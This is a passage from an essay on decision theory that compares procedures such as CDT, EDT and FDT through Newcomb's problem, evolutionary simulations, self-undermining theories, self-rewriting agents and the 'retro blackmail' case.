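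Demski replies to MacAskill that FDT was meant to be an umbrella term for a family of theories, and that UDT is more precise. If a single-player problem specifies how everything else responds to each policy, the best policy is the one with the highest expected utility under the agent's prior, so one can work out the best policy in counterfactual blackmail or counterfactual mugging without supposing anything impossible. Similarly, a programmer deciding which program to install can easily suppose that she installs a different one, but she still has to find out who will read it and what else in the world runs something similar.

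## Calculating what a procedure is worth

Before the programmer installs anything, she can put a number on each candidate program. She lists the kinds of situation the program might face, in enough detail to include facts the program won't see, such as whether a box is full. For each one, she multiplies the probability of that situation, if she installs the program, by the utility of what the program would do there. She then adds up the products and subtracts the cost of installing the program. In symbols, the value of a procedure D is

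V(D) = Σ P(s if the agent adopts D) × U(D(s), s) − C(D),

where s ranges over the situations, D(s) is the act that D returns in s, and C(D) is the cost of adopting D.

Inside the Cartesian boundary, D can change the probabilities only through the acts it has already produced. Outside it, D can make a situation more or less likely before the agent has done anything. The cost includes money, effort and any other effect D has that doesn't come through the acts. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) gives the example of a person who follows CDT, becomes too introspective and ends up less happy, even if the acts are good.

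### How accurate a predictor has to be

In Newcomb's problem, the agent will find either a full box or an empty one. Let r be the probability that the predictor is right about an agent, whichever procedure the agent has adopted. Let b be the benefit of a favourable prediction ($1 million) and g what the agent gives up by taking one box ($1,000). Leaving costs aside, a one-boxing procedure is worth rb and a two-boxing procedure is worth (1 − r)b + g. One-boxing is worth more if

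r > 1/2 + g/(2b).

With the usual prizes, this gives a threshold of 50.05%, the same as for an evidential agent choosing a single act. If the large prize is only ten times the small one, the threshold is 55%, as Neal (2026) points out in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. At 60% accuracy and the usual prizes, one-boxing is worth $600,000 and two-boxing is worth $401,000. Robert Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes at that accuracy. Neal, who defends two-boxing in realistic versions of the problem, thinks many people would take only one.

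The same formula gives the 75% threshold for the prisoner's dilemma against a near-copy, where the agent gains b = 2 if the other player cooperates and gives up g = 1 by cooperating itself. At 75%, a cooperating procedure is worth 0.75 × 2 = 1.5, and a defecting one is worth 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5.

r has to describe how the prediction would vary with the procedure the agent adopts, and a predictor's track record may not show this. Sjölander imagines someone setting an agent's decision theory from outside, perhaps through education. The agent's average payoff is the small prize times the chance that it takes both boxes, plus the large prize times the chance that the predictor expects it to take one. A one-boxing theory therefore does better only if setting it raises the chance of a one-box prediction by more than g/b, or a tenth of a percentage point. Monday's choice raises this chance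 by 60 points with the predictor that read Ana's procedure on Tuesday, but doesn't change it with the DNA tester, which is just as accurate.

Neal discusses a game show that Viger and colleagues invented, in which an oracle has been right 99% of the time. One contestant is a graduate student in philosophy, and the oracle asked her only about being one. If she knows that nearly all such students take both boxes, she can infer that her opaque box is empty whatever procedure she uses. One-boxing would get her nothing, and two-boxing would get her $1,000. The 99% figure may be correct for contestants as a group, but she would be wrong to use it in her own calculation.

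A procedure can also randomise. Neal describes a population in which half the people take one box with a probability of 80% and the other half with a probability of 20%. A predictor that can tell the groups apart and always predicts each person's more likely choice is right 80% of the time. Someone who adopts the 80% procedure is guaranteed a full box and gets the extra $1,000 one time in five, so the procedure is worth $1,000,200, which is $200 more than always taking one box. Nozick ruled this out by having the predictor leave the box empty for anyone who randomises, a restriction Neal considers unmotivated. Sjölander's general condition for the best mixture is that the agent should raise its chance of taking both boxes until a further increase would lose as much through the prediction as it gains from the small prize.

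### Rare predictors and the cost of adoption

Suppose an agent puts the chance of ever meeting a predictor with a million dollars at 1 in 10,000, and the predictor would be 90% accurate. If they meet, a one-boxing procedure is worth $799,000 more than a two-boxing one. Dividing by 10,000 gives an expected advantage of $79.90. If the two procedures are otherwise equally good, the agent should pay up to about $80 to have the one-boxing procedure. Spending $500 on it would make sense only if the chance of meeting the predictor were above roughly 1 in 1,600.

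Small losses on other choices can cancel the benefit. If the new procedure did a tenth of a cent worse on each of 100,000 everyday choices, it would lose $100. The $80 estimate also depends on the agent valuing a million dollars a thousand times as much as $1,000. If it values the million only a hundred times as much, the procedure is worth about $8.

The agent also has to include situations where one-boxing does badly. Suppose a second predictor, also 90% accurate, fills the opaque box only for people it expects to take both boxes. The agent is equally likely to meet either predictor and will know which one it has met.

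| Procedure | Usual predictor | Reversed predictor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take one box | $900,000 | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| Always take both boxes | $101,000 | $901,000 | $501,000 |
| Take one box from the usual predictor and both from the reversed one | $900,000 | $901,000 | $900,500 |

Always taking one box would be slightly worse here than always taking both, but a procedure that responds to the details of the problem does far better than either. This is a reason to compare general procedures instead of fixed habits.

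### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers often ask two-boxers why, if they are so smart, they aren't rich. David Lewis answered for the two-boxers in *Why Aincha Rich* (1981). He wrote that they never had a choice about whether to have a million, because the millions were already out of reach when they chose, and that they were poor because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". Lewis quotes Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who concluded that if someone predicts behaviour very well and richly rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will do well.

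Both sides accept the same figures. Suppose 1,000 people face a predictor that is 90% accurate, and half of them take one box.

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 one-boxers | 450 get $1,000,000 | 50 get $0 | $900,000 |
| 500 two-boxers | 50 get $1,001,000 | 450 get $1,000 | $101,000 |

One-boxers point to the last column. Two-boxers compare people whose boxes had the same contents, and in each of those columns the people who took both boxes have $1,000 more. They think this is the right comparison because nobody standing in front of the boxes can change which column they are in. A causal decision theorist could add that an act should get credit for the wealth it creates, not for wealth already in the box.

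However, someone who adopts a procedure before the predictor examines it can move between the columns, so for her the averages show the effect of the choice. The taunt is therefore much more persuasive as an argument about procedures than about acts.

Greene (2018) argues in *Success-First Decision Theories* that the predictor rewards people for being likely to take one box, not for being irrational, and would pay them just as much if taking one box were rational. Greene reads Lewis, Gibbard and Harper as claiming only that the rewarded act is irrational. He thinks people who judge rationality by the effects of acts should accept that rational agents sometimes end up worse off.

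### Tying rationality to success

Greene prefers a *success-first* approach, in which the best decision theory is the one whose users do best on average. He finds it odd to regard an agent's rationality as a hindrance. He thinks that among agents with the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck, the ones who tend to do best are the most rational.

He compares a decision theorist to a pharmaceutical scientist testing a drug. The experiments take place in thought, and they have three steps:

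1. Describe everything the agent believes that bears on the decision.
2. Imagine a situation in which those beliefs are accurate.
3. Work out the average results of the different acts or decision theories in that situation.

The result depends on what the experimenter varies. If she varies the act and holds fixed everything the act doesn't affect, taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more. If she varies the decision theory and then lets the predictor examine each agent, those with a one-boxing theory tend to get $1 million and the rest tend to get $1,000. Greene concludes that, for a theorist who cares about causes, the dispute over Newcomb's problem is about what to vary rather than which kind of expected utility to use.

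This approach doesn't vindicate evidential decision theory (EDT). In the version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent, agents who follow evidential or causal decision theory take both boxes and tend to end up poor, while an agent with a more successful theory takes only one. In the smoking lesion problem, neither an agent's act nor its theory affects the lesion, so a theory that forbids smoking makes its users give up a pleasure without preventing cancer.

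Greene draws partly on Thomas Schelling's work on coordination. Two people in separate rooms each name "heads" or "tails", and both win a prize if their answers match. Standard game theory gives them no reason to prefer either answer, and if they pick at random they win half the time. In practice, a large majority say "heads". If 90% do, two strangers will match 82% of the time. Schelling thought a rule that works this well is rational, whether or not anyone can derive it from axioms.

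In a case called Death in Damascus, judging theories by their success can give a different answer from judging acts by their effects. Death predicts whether a traveller will go to Damascus or Aleppo, and waits in that city. In a version by Arif Ahmed, the traveller can pay $1 to let a coin that Death can't predict make the choice. About half of those who pay survive, and nearly everyone else dies, so Greene thinks a successful theory would have the traveller pay. It is less clear that the effects of paying justify it, since going to Aleppo after the toss seems to have the same effects as going there without it, apart from the lost dollar.

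Turning this approach into a full theory is difficult. Christopher Meacham's *cohesive decision theory*, which Greene examines, resembles policy selection, with the agent scoring strategies that each specify an act for every possible decision problem. It scores them using the probabilities it would have with no evidence. If it evaluates strategies causally, its score for one-boxing depends on how likely it is that the prediction has yet to be made, and Greene doubts that an agent with no evidence would have a definite probability for this. He suggests that FDT might avoid this difficulty, and also suspects that no theory does best in every suitable problem.

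### Problems that single out a theory

Any decision theory will do badly if somebody punishes its users for using it. For example, a demon might kill everyone who uses CDT, whatever they do. Greene thinks such a case has no bearing on how good CDT is, just as a trial in which somebody poisons every patient who takes a flu medicine has no bearing on how good the medicine is.

He therefore counts only *theory-extensional* problems, in which the conditions for reward and punishment make no essential reference to the agent's decision theory. Newcomb's problem qualifies because the predictor responds only to how many boxes the agent will take. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly hold that a fair problem may punish predicted acts but not a decision procedure as such.

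This restriction seems reasonable, but it is hard to state precisely. A rule can often single out a theory's users by what they would do, without naming the theory. For instance, a demon could fine everyone who would take one box when both are transparent and would also smoke in the lesion problem. This describes FDT agents fairly well, though it mentions only acts. Or a machine could contain a copy of one agent's program and pay anyone whose act differs from the copy's. That agent can never win, even though the rule is the same for everybody.

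The restriction also serves a different purpose from the value formula. A philosopher asking which theory is correct may have good reason to ignore the demon, but an agent choosing a procedure can't ignore it if it might exist. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of meeting an official who fines FDT users $1 million, whatever they do. This lowers FDT's value by $100, which is more than the $80 it would gain from the equally rare predictor. Even if the agent thinks FDT is the correct theory, it might then do better with another one-boxing procedure that the official doesn't fine.

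Similarly, Greene excludes limits on time and thought when studying ideal agents, but includes them when asking which theory works best for an agent that has them.

### An evolutionary simulation

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) tries to settle the matter by simulation instead of philosophical argument. In the main experiment, a population of 10,000 agents plays the prisoner's dilemma in random pairs. Each player gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets 1. With these payoffs, cooperating with a near-copy is again the better choice only if the two players' choices match more than 75% of the time.

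One third of the agents always defect, one third always cooperate, and the rest use FDT. Topper counts the defectors as CDT agents because CDT agents always defect in a one-off game. Before choosing, each player receives a signal of the other's type, which is correct 90% of the time. An FDT agent that receives the signal "FDT" reasons that another FDT agent with the same signal must make the same choice, so it cooperates. It defects if it receives either of the other two signals.

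Topper's formulas give the following average payoffs in the first generation.

| | Against a defector | Against a cooperator | Against an FDT agent | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDT agent | 3.85 | 9.85 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Defector (CDT) | 4 | 10 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Cooperator | 1 | 7 | 1.3 | 3.1 |

The FDT agents' entire advantage comes from playing each other. They do slightly worse than the defectors against the other two types, because they occasionally mistake those opponents for FDT agents.

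After every 100 rounds, the simulation copies 1% of the agents, removes 1%, and assigns a random type to 0.1%. Agents with high scores are more likely to be copied, and those with low scores are more likely to be removed. FDT agents eventually dominate the population if the signal is at least about 65% accurate. If it is at most 60% accurate, they always defect and spread no faster than the defectors. The random changes of type also let FDT agents take over a population that consists mostly of defectors. Without these changes, the defectors keep their majority of about nine to one.

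Topper ran a similar contest with a transparent version of Newcomb's problem, using prizes of 10,000 and 1,000 and a predictor that was 99% accurate. An FDT agent expects 9,910 and a CDT agent expects 1,100, so FDT spread very quickly. When Topper picked the prizes and the accuracy at random, FDT soon dominated in three of the first six runs, and the predictor was at least 68.9% accurate in all three.

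In the last contest, everyone names a number from 0 to 100 and tries to guess two thirds of the average. The population starts with equal numbers of agents that guess randomly, use CDT and use FDT. In the first round, the CDT agents guess 23.68 and the FDT agents guess 21.05. The FDT guess is exactly two thirds of the average if the random guesses average 50. The population eventually settles at about 78% FDT and 22% CDT.

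The CDT agents lose this game because of how Topper programmed them. They leave other CDT agents out of their estimate of the average, reasoning that their own guess doesn't influence the others. But a CDT agent can predict people it doesn't influence, just as a driver can expect heavy traffic at rush hour. If the CDT agents had expected other CDT agents to reason as they did, both groups would have correctly guessed 20. Topper concedes that his model of CDT is rather shallow here.

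The prisoner's dilemma results also depend on how the game is designed. The signal identifies an agent's type rather than its likely act. An agent with another procedure that cooperated in the same cases would send a different signal, so the FDT agents would defect against it. This comes close to rewarding agents for the theory they use rather than for how they act. The agents also can't fake their signals, thinking doesn't reduce their payoffs, and they know how accurate the signal is and how common each type is.

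Topper left EDT out of the simulation, citing its problems and unpopularity. An evidential agent could treat its own choice as evidence about other evidential agents and cooperate with them in much the same way, so the simulation doesn't show that FDT is better than EDT. It shows how agents that can recognise their own kind might spread by cooperating with each other. A two-boxer can accept this and still deny that cooperating is rational, because an agent's reproductive success in the simulation depends partly on how others respond to its type.

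### Eight meanings of "better"

The blog post *Decision Theory Anti-realism* argues that there is no fact about which decision theory is better until one says what "better" means. It lists eight possible comparisons.

| What one imagines or compares | Which theory does better |
|---|---|
| A miracle overrides the agent's programming at the moment of choice, so that it chooses as the theory directs | CDT |
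| Actual agents who more often make the choices the theory favours | EDT |
| Actual agents who adopt or apply the theory | Depends on the problems |
| A miracle changes the agent's make-up at the start, so that its choices fit the theory more closely | Depends on the problems |
| The same early miracle, but the agent now applies the theory | Depends on the problems |
| Agents whose programming inclines them to adopt the theory when they consider it | Depends on the problems |
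| Programmers who make their agents reason in a way that favours a certain choice | Depends on the problems |
| Programmers who are themselves inclined to adopt or apply the theory | Depends on the problems |

In Newcomb's problem, a miracle at the moment of choice comes too late to affect the prediction, so taking both boxes does better. A miracle at the start changes the program the predictor reads. If the predictor is 90% accurate, making the agent a one-boxer at that stage yields $799,000 more on average than making it a two-boxer.

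How well an agent does can also depend on whether it applies a theory or merely acts as the theory directs, since a demon might punish only those who apply it. Comparing programmers by the theory they accept can also give a different result from comparing agents by the theory they use. A programmer who accepts CDT may write agents that take one box, and those agents could do very well even though agents that use CDT do badly.

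The post compares an agent in Newcomb's problem to someone who has fallen off the Empire State Building and is passing the fifth floor. Under a "Floating Decision Theory", he should float gently to the ground. That would be the best thing to do, but he can't do it, so the advice doesn't count in the theory's favor. Similarly, if a perfect predictor has foreseen that an agent will take one box, the agent can't really take two. A commenter replies that anyone who could float should, and that a decision theory only has to handle the options an agent has.

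Another commenter objects that people can care about how they decide as well as about the results, which would make all eight comparisons incomplete. For example, someone who trades a car for a motorcycle, trades the motorcycle for a sports car, and then sells the sports car may lose $15 overall but have enjoyed driving all three.

For a top-level choice, the ambiguity is less serious than the post suggests. A programmer deciding what to install wants to know what will happen if she installs each program, and comparisons between other programmers matter to her only as evidence about that. People can still disagree about what to hold fixed when answering her question, although the post says that a question this specific leaves nothing to debate.

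Sjölander also thinks any claim about which theory performs best needs an explicit measure of performance. His measure is the average payoff a population would get if a policymaker set the same theory for everyone in it. He proves that CDT does at least as well as EDT by this measure if agents have accurate beliefs and their theory affects their payoffs only through their acts. He also defines a *personal decision theory*, in which each agent maximises its own expected payoff instead of the population's average, and proves that no theory does better under the same conditions.

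Suppose 70% of people would be better off smoking and 30% would be better off not smoking. If everyone follows the population average, they all smoke and 70% choose correctly, whereas everyone chooses correctly if each person knows which option is better for them and acts on it. Many causal decision theorists would also call this second method CDT, since Lewis's formula already uses each agent's own probabilities. Sjölander's guarantee doesn't apply to Newcomb's problem if the predictor responds to the agent's theory, because the theory then affects the payoff other than through the agent's act.

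### Scores and reasons

A more basic objection is that one shouldn't choose a decision theory by its results in a list of cases. A theory gets a case right when there are good reasons for the act it favours, so the choice of theory should rest on those reasons. One reason might be that an agent should prefer an act that would certainly cause a better outcome than the alternative. Another might be that an agent should act in whatever way gives it the best evidence of a good outcome. One can judge these principles directly, and use puzzling cases mainly to discover them.

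On this view, it would be a mistake to decide that a person *is* her decision algorithm just because that would make cooperating with a copy the right choice. Whether she is her algorithm is a separate question, and the answer should affect whether she cooperates.

This objection seems right about using intuitions to score procedures, but it is less damaging to someone who chooses a procedure by adding up payoffs. If an agent wants money, it has a reason to adopt the procedure that can be expected to bring it more money, and that reason doesn't depend on any prior verdict about Newcomb's problem.

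But the agent must still interpret "if the agent adopts D" in the value formula, and the payoffs don't determine the right interpretation. Suppose Ana knows that she faces the DNA tester. If she counts only the effects of adopting a procedure, the box is 50% likely to be full either way, so a one-boxing procedure is worth $500,000 and a two-boxing one $501,000. If she treats her choice as evidence about her genes, the figures are $800,000 and $201,000. Both calculations are consistent with the fact that people with one-boxing procedures are richer on average in her world. To choose between the calculations, Ana needs a reason to count or ignore a correlation that her choice doesn't cause.

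## Which theory makes the choice, and when

Ana's two calculations differ because one is causal and the other is evidential, so choosing between them means choosing between decision theories. She could use another theory to decide, but then she would need a reason to use that theory, and so on without end. In practice she has to start with the procedure she already uses, and if that procedure is bad, it may also be bad at picking its replacement.

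### Would a theory choose itself?

A partial solution is to ask of each theory whether an agent using it to choose a theory could choose that same theory. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, traces this question to Brian Skyrms. In 1982, Skyrms called a series of decision problems a *world* and asked which theory an agent should adopt for a whole world. He noticed that for some worlds a theory might recommend a conflicting theory, while for others it would recommend itself. Pettigrew calls a theory *self-undermining* if choosing it is impermissible by its own standards.

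Pettigrew prefers this test to the more familiar one, which looks for situations where following a theory loses money. Suppose someone who uses Maximin can have either 1 for certain or 3 if it rains, and then either 1 for certain or 3 if it doesn't rain. They will take the certain option both times, for a total of 2, although taking both gambles would have brought in 3 whatever the weather. But this is only one pair of choices, and using Maximin might make up for the loss elsewhere. Weighing its failures against its successes requires a decision theory, and Pettigrew uses the one under examination so that its defenders can't complain of an unfair standard.

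The test can rule out theories, but it can't identify the best of those that remain. A theory that permits every option passes, because it also permits choosing itself. Maximin passes too, because an agent might face a problem in which every option pays the lowest possible amount. All theories then have the same worst case, so Maximin permits any of them. Yet as the blog post *Self-recommending decision theories* points out, someone who uses Maximin would take £1 for certain over a gamble with a 99% chance of £10 trillion and a 1% chance of 99p.

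### Expected utility and attitudes to risk

In Pettigrew's meta decision problem, an agent chooses a theory without knowing which ordinary problem it will face. The expected utility of using a theory D is

EU(D) = Σ P(d) × (the expected utility, in problem d, of the option D selects),

where the sum runs over the possible problems. Expected utility theory selects the best option in each problem, so it makes every term as large as possible, and the total is as large as possible too. An agent that maximises expected utility can therefore always choose to go on doing so.

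The same reasoning can fail for a risk-averse agent. The blog post gives an example with two equally likely problems and two equally likely states of the world.

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 1, option A | 3 | 6 |
| Problem 1, option B | 2 | 8 |
| Problem 2, option A | 4 | 19 |
| Problem 2, option B | 7 | 9 |

Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory lets a cautious agent give extra weight to bad outcomes. The agent starts with an option's worst payoff and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function of the probability of getting it. Suppose the function squares the probability. In Problem 1, option A guarantees 3 and has a 50% chance of 3 more, so it is worth 3 + 0.25 × 3 = 3.75. Option B is worth 2 + 0.25 × 6 = 3.5. In Problem 2, A is worth 7.75 and B is worth 7.5. The agent would choose A in both problems.

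Now suppose the agent has to choose a rule for both problems in advance. Each rule has four equally likely payoffs.

| Choice in Problem 1, then Problem 2 | Possible payoffs | Expected utility | Risk-weighted utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 3, 6, 4, 19 | 8.00 | 4.875 |
| A, B | 3, 6, 7, 9 | 6.25 | 5.063 |
| B, A | 2, 8, 4, 19 | 8.25 | 4.813 |
| B, B | 2, 8, 7, 9 | 6.50 | 5.125 |

If the cautious agent chose a rule in advance, it would choose B in both problems, although it would choose A in whichever one it faced. The main attraction of A in Problem 2 is the payoff of 19, but when the agent chooses in advance, it has only a one in four chance of getting 19, and the square of 1/4 is 1/16. An agent that maximises expected utility would choose B in Problem 1 and A in Problem 2, whether it chose in advance or when it faced each problem.

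Failing the test doesn't always mean the agent should switch to expected utility theory. In one of Pettigrew's calculations, an agent that squares probabilities would prefer to raise them to a power between 1.2 and 2, which would make it somewhat less cautious but wouldn't remove its caution altogether.

### Instructions for a stockbroker

*Choosing How to Choose* (Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek, 2025) develops the argument further. The agent now chooses among *picking strategies*, each of which specifies one option for every problem the agent might face. The paper uses preferences that the economist Maurice Allais described in the 1950s and that many people share.

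An investor may get the chance to buy one of two stocks. The safe stock pays £1 million. The risky one pays nothing if a certain company goes bust, which has a probability of 1 in 11, and £5 million otherwise. There is an 11% chance that the stocks will be on offer, and the investor has to leave instructions with her broker. The table shows her prospects in two versions of the case, one where she gets £1 million if the stocks aren't on offer and one where she gets nothing if they aren't.

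| If the stocks aren't on offer | "Buy the safe stock" | "Buy the risky stock" |
|---|---|---|
| She gets £1 million | £1 million for certain | 1% chance of nothing, 10% chance of £5 million, 89% chance of £1 million |
| She gets nothing | 11% chance of £1 million | 10% chance of £5 million |

Many people would give the safe instruction in the first row and the risky one in the second. Suppose the investor is one of them. If she would buy the risky stock when standing in the broker's office with both on offer, then in the first row she is telling her broker to do something she wouldn't do herself. If she would buy the safe one, the same is true of the second row. Even if she is indifferent, adding £1 to the risky stock's payoffs recreates the conflict.

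One could object that the 11% and the £1 million were picked to cause trouble, and that real investors are uncertain about a much wider range of offers. Pettigrew and colleagues admit they have no general result, but they tried 15 attitudes to risk, nine probabilities and 25 ways of spreading uncertainty over a large class of problems. In every combination, the agent would have preferred a strategy that its own theory ruled out. A defender of risk-weighting could also claim that the investor should revise her probabilities when she learns which problem she faces, even if she learns nothing about the world from it. The researchers think this is possible but has drawbacks.

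Pettigrew (2025, *Lecture 4*) turns the test into a question about delegation. A theory is strongly self-undermining if its users wouldn't be happy to let anyone who uses it choose for them, and weakly self-undermining if they would be happy with some of its users but not others. The weaker failure affects theories for people who can't give exact probabilities. A bettor might say only that a player's chance of winning a match is between 30% and 60%. Under a rule called E-Admissibility, she may take any option that is best for some probability in this range. But if she uses 30% for one bet and 60% for another, she may end up with a combination that no single probability supports. Pettigrew and colleagues show that she often can't pick at random among the permitted options either. She has to settle on one probability and use it throughout, which makes her behave much like someone who started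 with an exact probability.

### When the procedure changes the problem

All of these results assume that the states of the world are independent of the agent's options, as in L. J. Savage's 1954 version of expected utility theory. In a meta decision problem, this means that the probability of facing any given problem is the same whichever theory the agent adopts. Pettigrew and colleagues allow the problem to carry information about the world. For example, an unusually cheap offer of flood insurance might be evidence that a flood is unlikely, and expected utility theory still passes if the agent updates on the offer. But the proof fails if the agent's decision procedure affects which offers it receives.

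Suppose that in Newcomb's problem a causal agent can change its procedure today, and a predictor that is 90% accurate will read the procedure tomorrow. CDT yields $1,000 more than a one-boxing procedure in each problem the agent might face, whether the box is full or empty. But the weights P(d) on these problems depend on the procedure, because a one-boxing procedure makes a full box much more likely. The agent therefore expects to gain $799,000 by replacing CDT with the one-boxing procedure.

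This causal calculation compares the effects of one act, the rewriting, so the agent applies CDT correctly when it abandons CDT. Pettigrew and colleagues accept this. They describe a two-boxer who would pay for a pill that turned her into a one-boxer before the prediction, and they don't consider her inconsistent, because the pill causes her to face a better problem. Their objection applies only when the choice of strategy has no bearing on what the agent will face. In a lecture handout, Pettigrew raises the possibility that every theory undermines itself once states can depend on acts.

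Some failures of the test are due more to the agent than to the theory. Meacham imagines someone who knows that a coin has landed heads but will forget this before she can bet on it. She would do better to adopt the rule "always bet on heads" than to rely on a theory that she will apply using her faulty later beliefs. Similarly, someone who expects her values to change might not want her later self to pursue the new ones. Meacham sets such cases aside by considering only agents that expect to update properly, keep the same values and follow their theory. He finds that CDT and EDT can both fail the test even for these agents.

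His example for CDT has no predictor. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, the first half the size of the apple, the next a quarter, and so on. He offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he offers them all within two minutes. Eve values each piece in proportion to its size, with the whole apple worth 1, but she loses 10 if she accepts infinitely many pieces. Accepting one more piece never turns a finite number into an infinite one, so she does better by accepting each piece, whatever she does about the others. Following CDT, she eats the whole apple and ends up with −9. A rule of accepting only the first 100 pieces would have given her almost the whole apple without the penalty. A causal agent that could choose a rule before the first offer would not choose CDT, because a rule, unlike a single act, controls all of the choices.

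### Before and after copying

A causal agent's willingness to give up CDT depends on when it gets the chance. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that is going to play the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. The payoffs are the same as before, and the events happen in this order:

1. The agent can rewrite its decision procedure.
2. Someone copies the agent.
3. Each of the two agents can rewrite its own procedure.
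4. They play.

At step 1, whatever the agent writes will end up in both players. If it keeps CDT, both will defect and it will get 1. If it rewrites itself to cooperate, both will cooperate and it will get 2, so it rewrites itself. (This assumes that the players can't tell which of them is the original. If they could, and the agent cared only about the original's payoff, it would do even better with a program that made the original defect and the copy cooperate.)

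Suppose the agent missed its chance to rewrite itself at step 1. At step 3, it has the same preferences, knows the same rules and can make the same change. But rewriting itself no longer affects the other player, so it expects to get 1 more by remaining a defector, whatever the other player does. The agent therefore declines to change. Its copy reasons the same way and also declines, so they both get 1.

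Soares and Fallenstein use the term *optimization target* for an agent's preferences together with its way of working out what would happen if it acted differently. Here the target changes even though the preferences stay the same, because the agent works out the effects of its acts from a later starting point. At step 1, the agent can foresee this change and expects its later self to choose badly by its present standards, so it would give something up to prevent this.

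### The procedure that CDT would choose

A causal agent that could rewrite itself however it liked would want a general procedure rather than a fixed policy of cooperating or one-boxing, since cooperating with strangers could leave it worse off. Soares and Fallenstein work out that an agent rewriting itself at time t would choose to follow, from then on, whatever plan would have had the best effects if adopted at t. This successor is sometimes called "son of CDT".

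To use the successor procedure, the agent keeps the causal model of the world it had at t. When a decision comes up, it works out how adopting each possible plan at t would have affected the outcome, then carries out its part of the best plan. If someone reads or copies the agent's program after t, the plan influences the reader or the copy, so the agent takes the correlation into account. If the reading or copying happened before t, the plan can't influence it, so the agent ignores the correlation.

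Suppose the agent rewrites itself at noon.

| Event | If it happened before noon | If it happens after noon |
|---|---|---|
| Someone copies the agent, and the two play the prisoner's dilemma | Defect | Cooperate |
| A predictor reads the agent's program and fills or empties a box | Take both boxes | Take one box |
| A blackmailer reads the program to find out whether the agent would pay | Pay | Refuse |

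The successor earns more than CDT because it does well in every problem of this sort that begins after noon. But it treats two equally accurate predictors differently if one read the program at 11 and the other at 1, because when the agent rewrote itself, it could still influence only the later prediction. To an agent that cares about influence, this is a good reason. Someone who cares only about how well the prediction matches the act will find the difference arbitrary, especially since an agent that rewrote itself at 10 would take one box from both.

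A causal agent should therefore rewrite itself as early as it can. One that runs for years before it can do so may leave many readable copies of itself behind.

### Retro blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein show how someone could exploit those copies. In *retro blackmail*, a researcher has the original source code of a wealthy artificial agent. The researcher makes the same threat as in counterfactual blackmail, with a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. But here the agent can rewrite itself after the researcher has taken the code and before the researcher decides. Both know this, so the researcher has to predict whether an agent with the original code would rewrite itself.

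The agent considers a change that would make it refuse to pay. The table shows its payoffs in millions of dollars.

| | Virus released | Virus not released |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the change | −150 | 0 |
| Decline the change | −100 | 0 |

Under CDT, the agent reasons that the researcher's decision depends on the old code, which it can no longer affect. If q is the probability that the researcher will release the virus, accepting the change costs $150q million on average and declining costs $100q million, so the agent declines. The researcher foresees this, releases the virus and collects $100 million. If the original code had led the agent to accept the change, the researcher would have foreseen that, and the agent would have lost nothing.

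The agent might even pay to avoid the change, because it expects the change to cost it an extra $50 million if the virus comes. According to Soares and Fallenstein, if the agent is certain that the researcher predicts it will avoid the change, it would pay up to $49 million to do so. It would then still have to pay the blackmailer, for a total loss of $149 million. If it thought the virus only 50% likely, it would pay up to about $25 million to avoid the change.

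Rewriting itself earlier wouldn't help the agent either. Even on its first day, before any researcher took an interest, its original code already existed, and a causal agent would reason that changing itself has no effect on a prediction based on that code. The successor to CDT has the same weakness, since it counts only what a plan could have caused from the moment of rewriting. Soares and Fallenstein add that evaluating policies instead of acts doesn't fix the problem if the agent still evaluates them by their causal effects. They think the agent must also recognise that the researcher is reasoning about the same algorithm, so if the agent accepts the change, the algorithm in the researcher's prediction accepts it too.

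A causal decision theorist could reply that the change would harm an agent whose code the researcher has already analysed. If a technician secretly installed the change at that point, the researcher would release the virus anyway and the agent would lose $150 million instead of $100 million. I think this reply is correct about the technician. It is less convincing about the agent's own choice, because the researcher predicted the agent's choice but not the technician's. This is the same disagreement as in Newcomb's problem, except that the agent is choosing whether to rewrite itself rather than which boxes to take.

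The programmer is in a better position than the agent because, before she finishes the original code, her choice influences everything anyone will later read in it. By CDT's own standard, she should therefore write an agent that refuses.

### Not knowing when the prediction happens

Unlike the agents in these examples, real agents may not know whether it is too late, and even a slight doubt can change what CDT favours.

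Suppose Ana is about to change her procedure, and a predictor who is 90% accurate reads it at some point before she faces the boxes. Let f be the probability that the reading will follow the change. If it does, a one-boxing procedure makes the box 90% likely to be full, and a two-boxing procedure makes it 10% likely. If the reading came first, her choice has no effect on the box. In either case, a two-boxing procedure gets her the extra $1,000. The causal advantage of a one-boxing procedure is therefore

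f × 0.8 × $1,000,000 − $1,000,

which is positive when f is above 0.125%, or 1 in 800. If she thinks there is even a 1% chance that the predictor hasn't read her procedure yet, one-boxing is worth $7,000 more. A less accurate predictor raises the threshold, but only to 0.5% at 60% accuracy. Smaller prizes matter more. If the large prize were only ten times the small one, f would have to be above 12.5% at 90% accuracy.

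This assumes that Ana still won't know the timing when she chooses. If she expects to find out before then, she can do slightly better by planning to take one box if the reading came after the change and two otherwise. If she is instead certain that the predictor has finished, f is 0, and CDT favours two boxes however accurate the predictor is.

An agent can also be unsure whether it is real or a simulation used to make the prediction. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* is based on the idea that the predictor in Newcomb's problem might simulate the agent, in which case the agent should perhaps give some probability to being the simulation. If the simulated agent takes one box, the predictor fills the real box. Suppose the simulation is perfect, and the agent cares about how much the real agent gets. One-boxing gains $1 million if the agent is simulated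 and loses $1,000 if it is real, so it is better under CDT when the chance of being simulated exceeds about 0.1%. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, causal agents with suitable beliefs about where they are can follow the policy that was best in advance.

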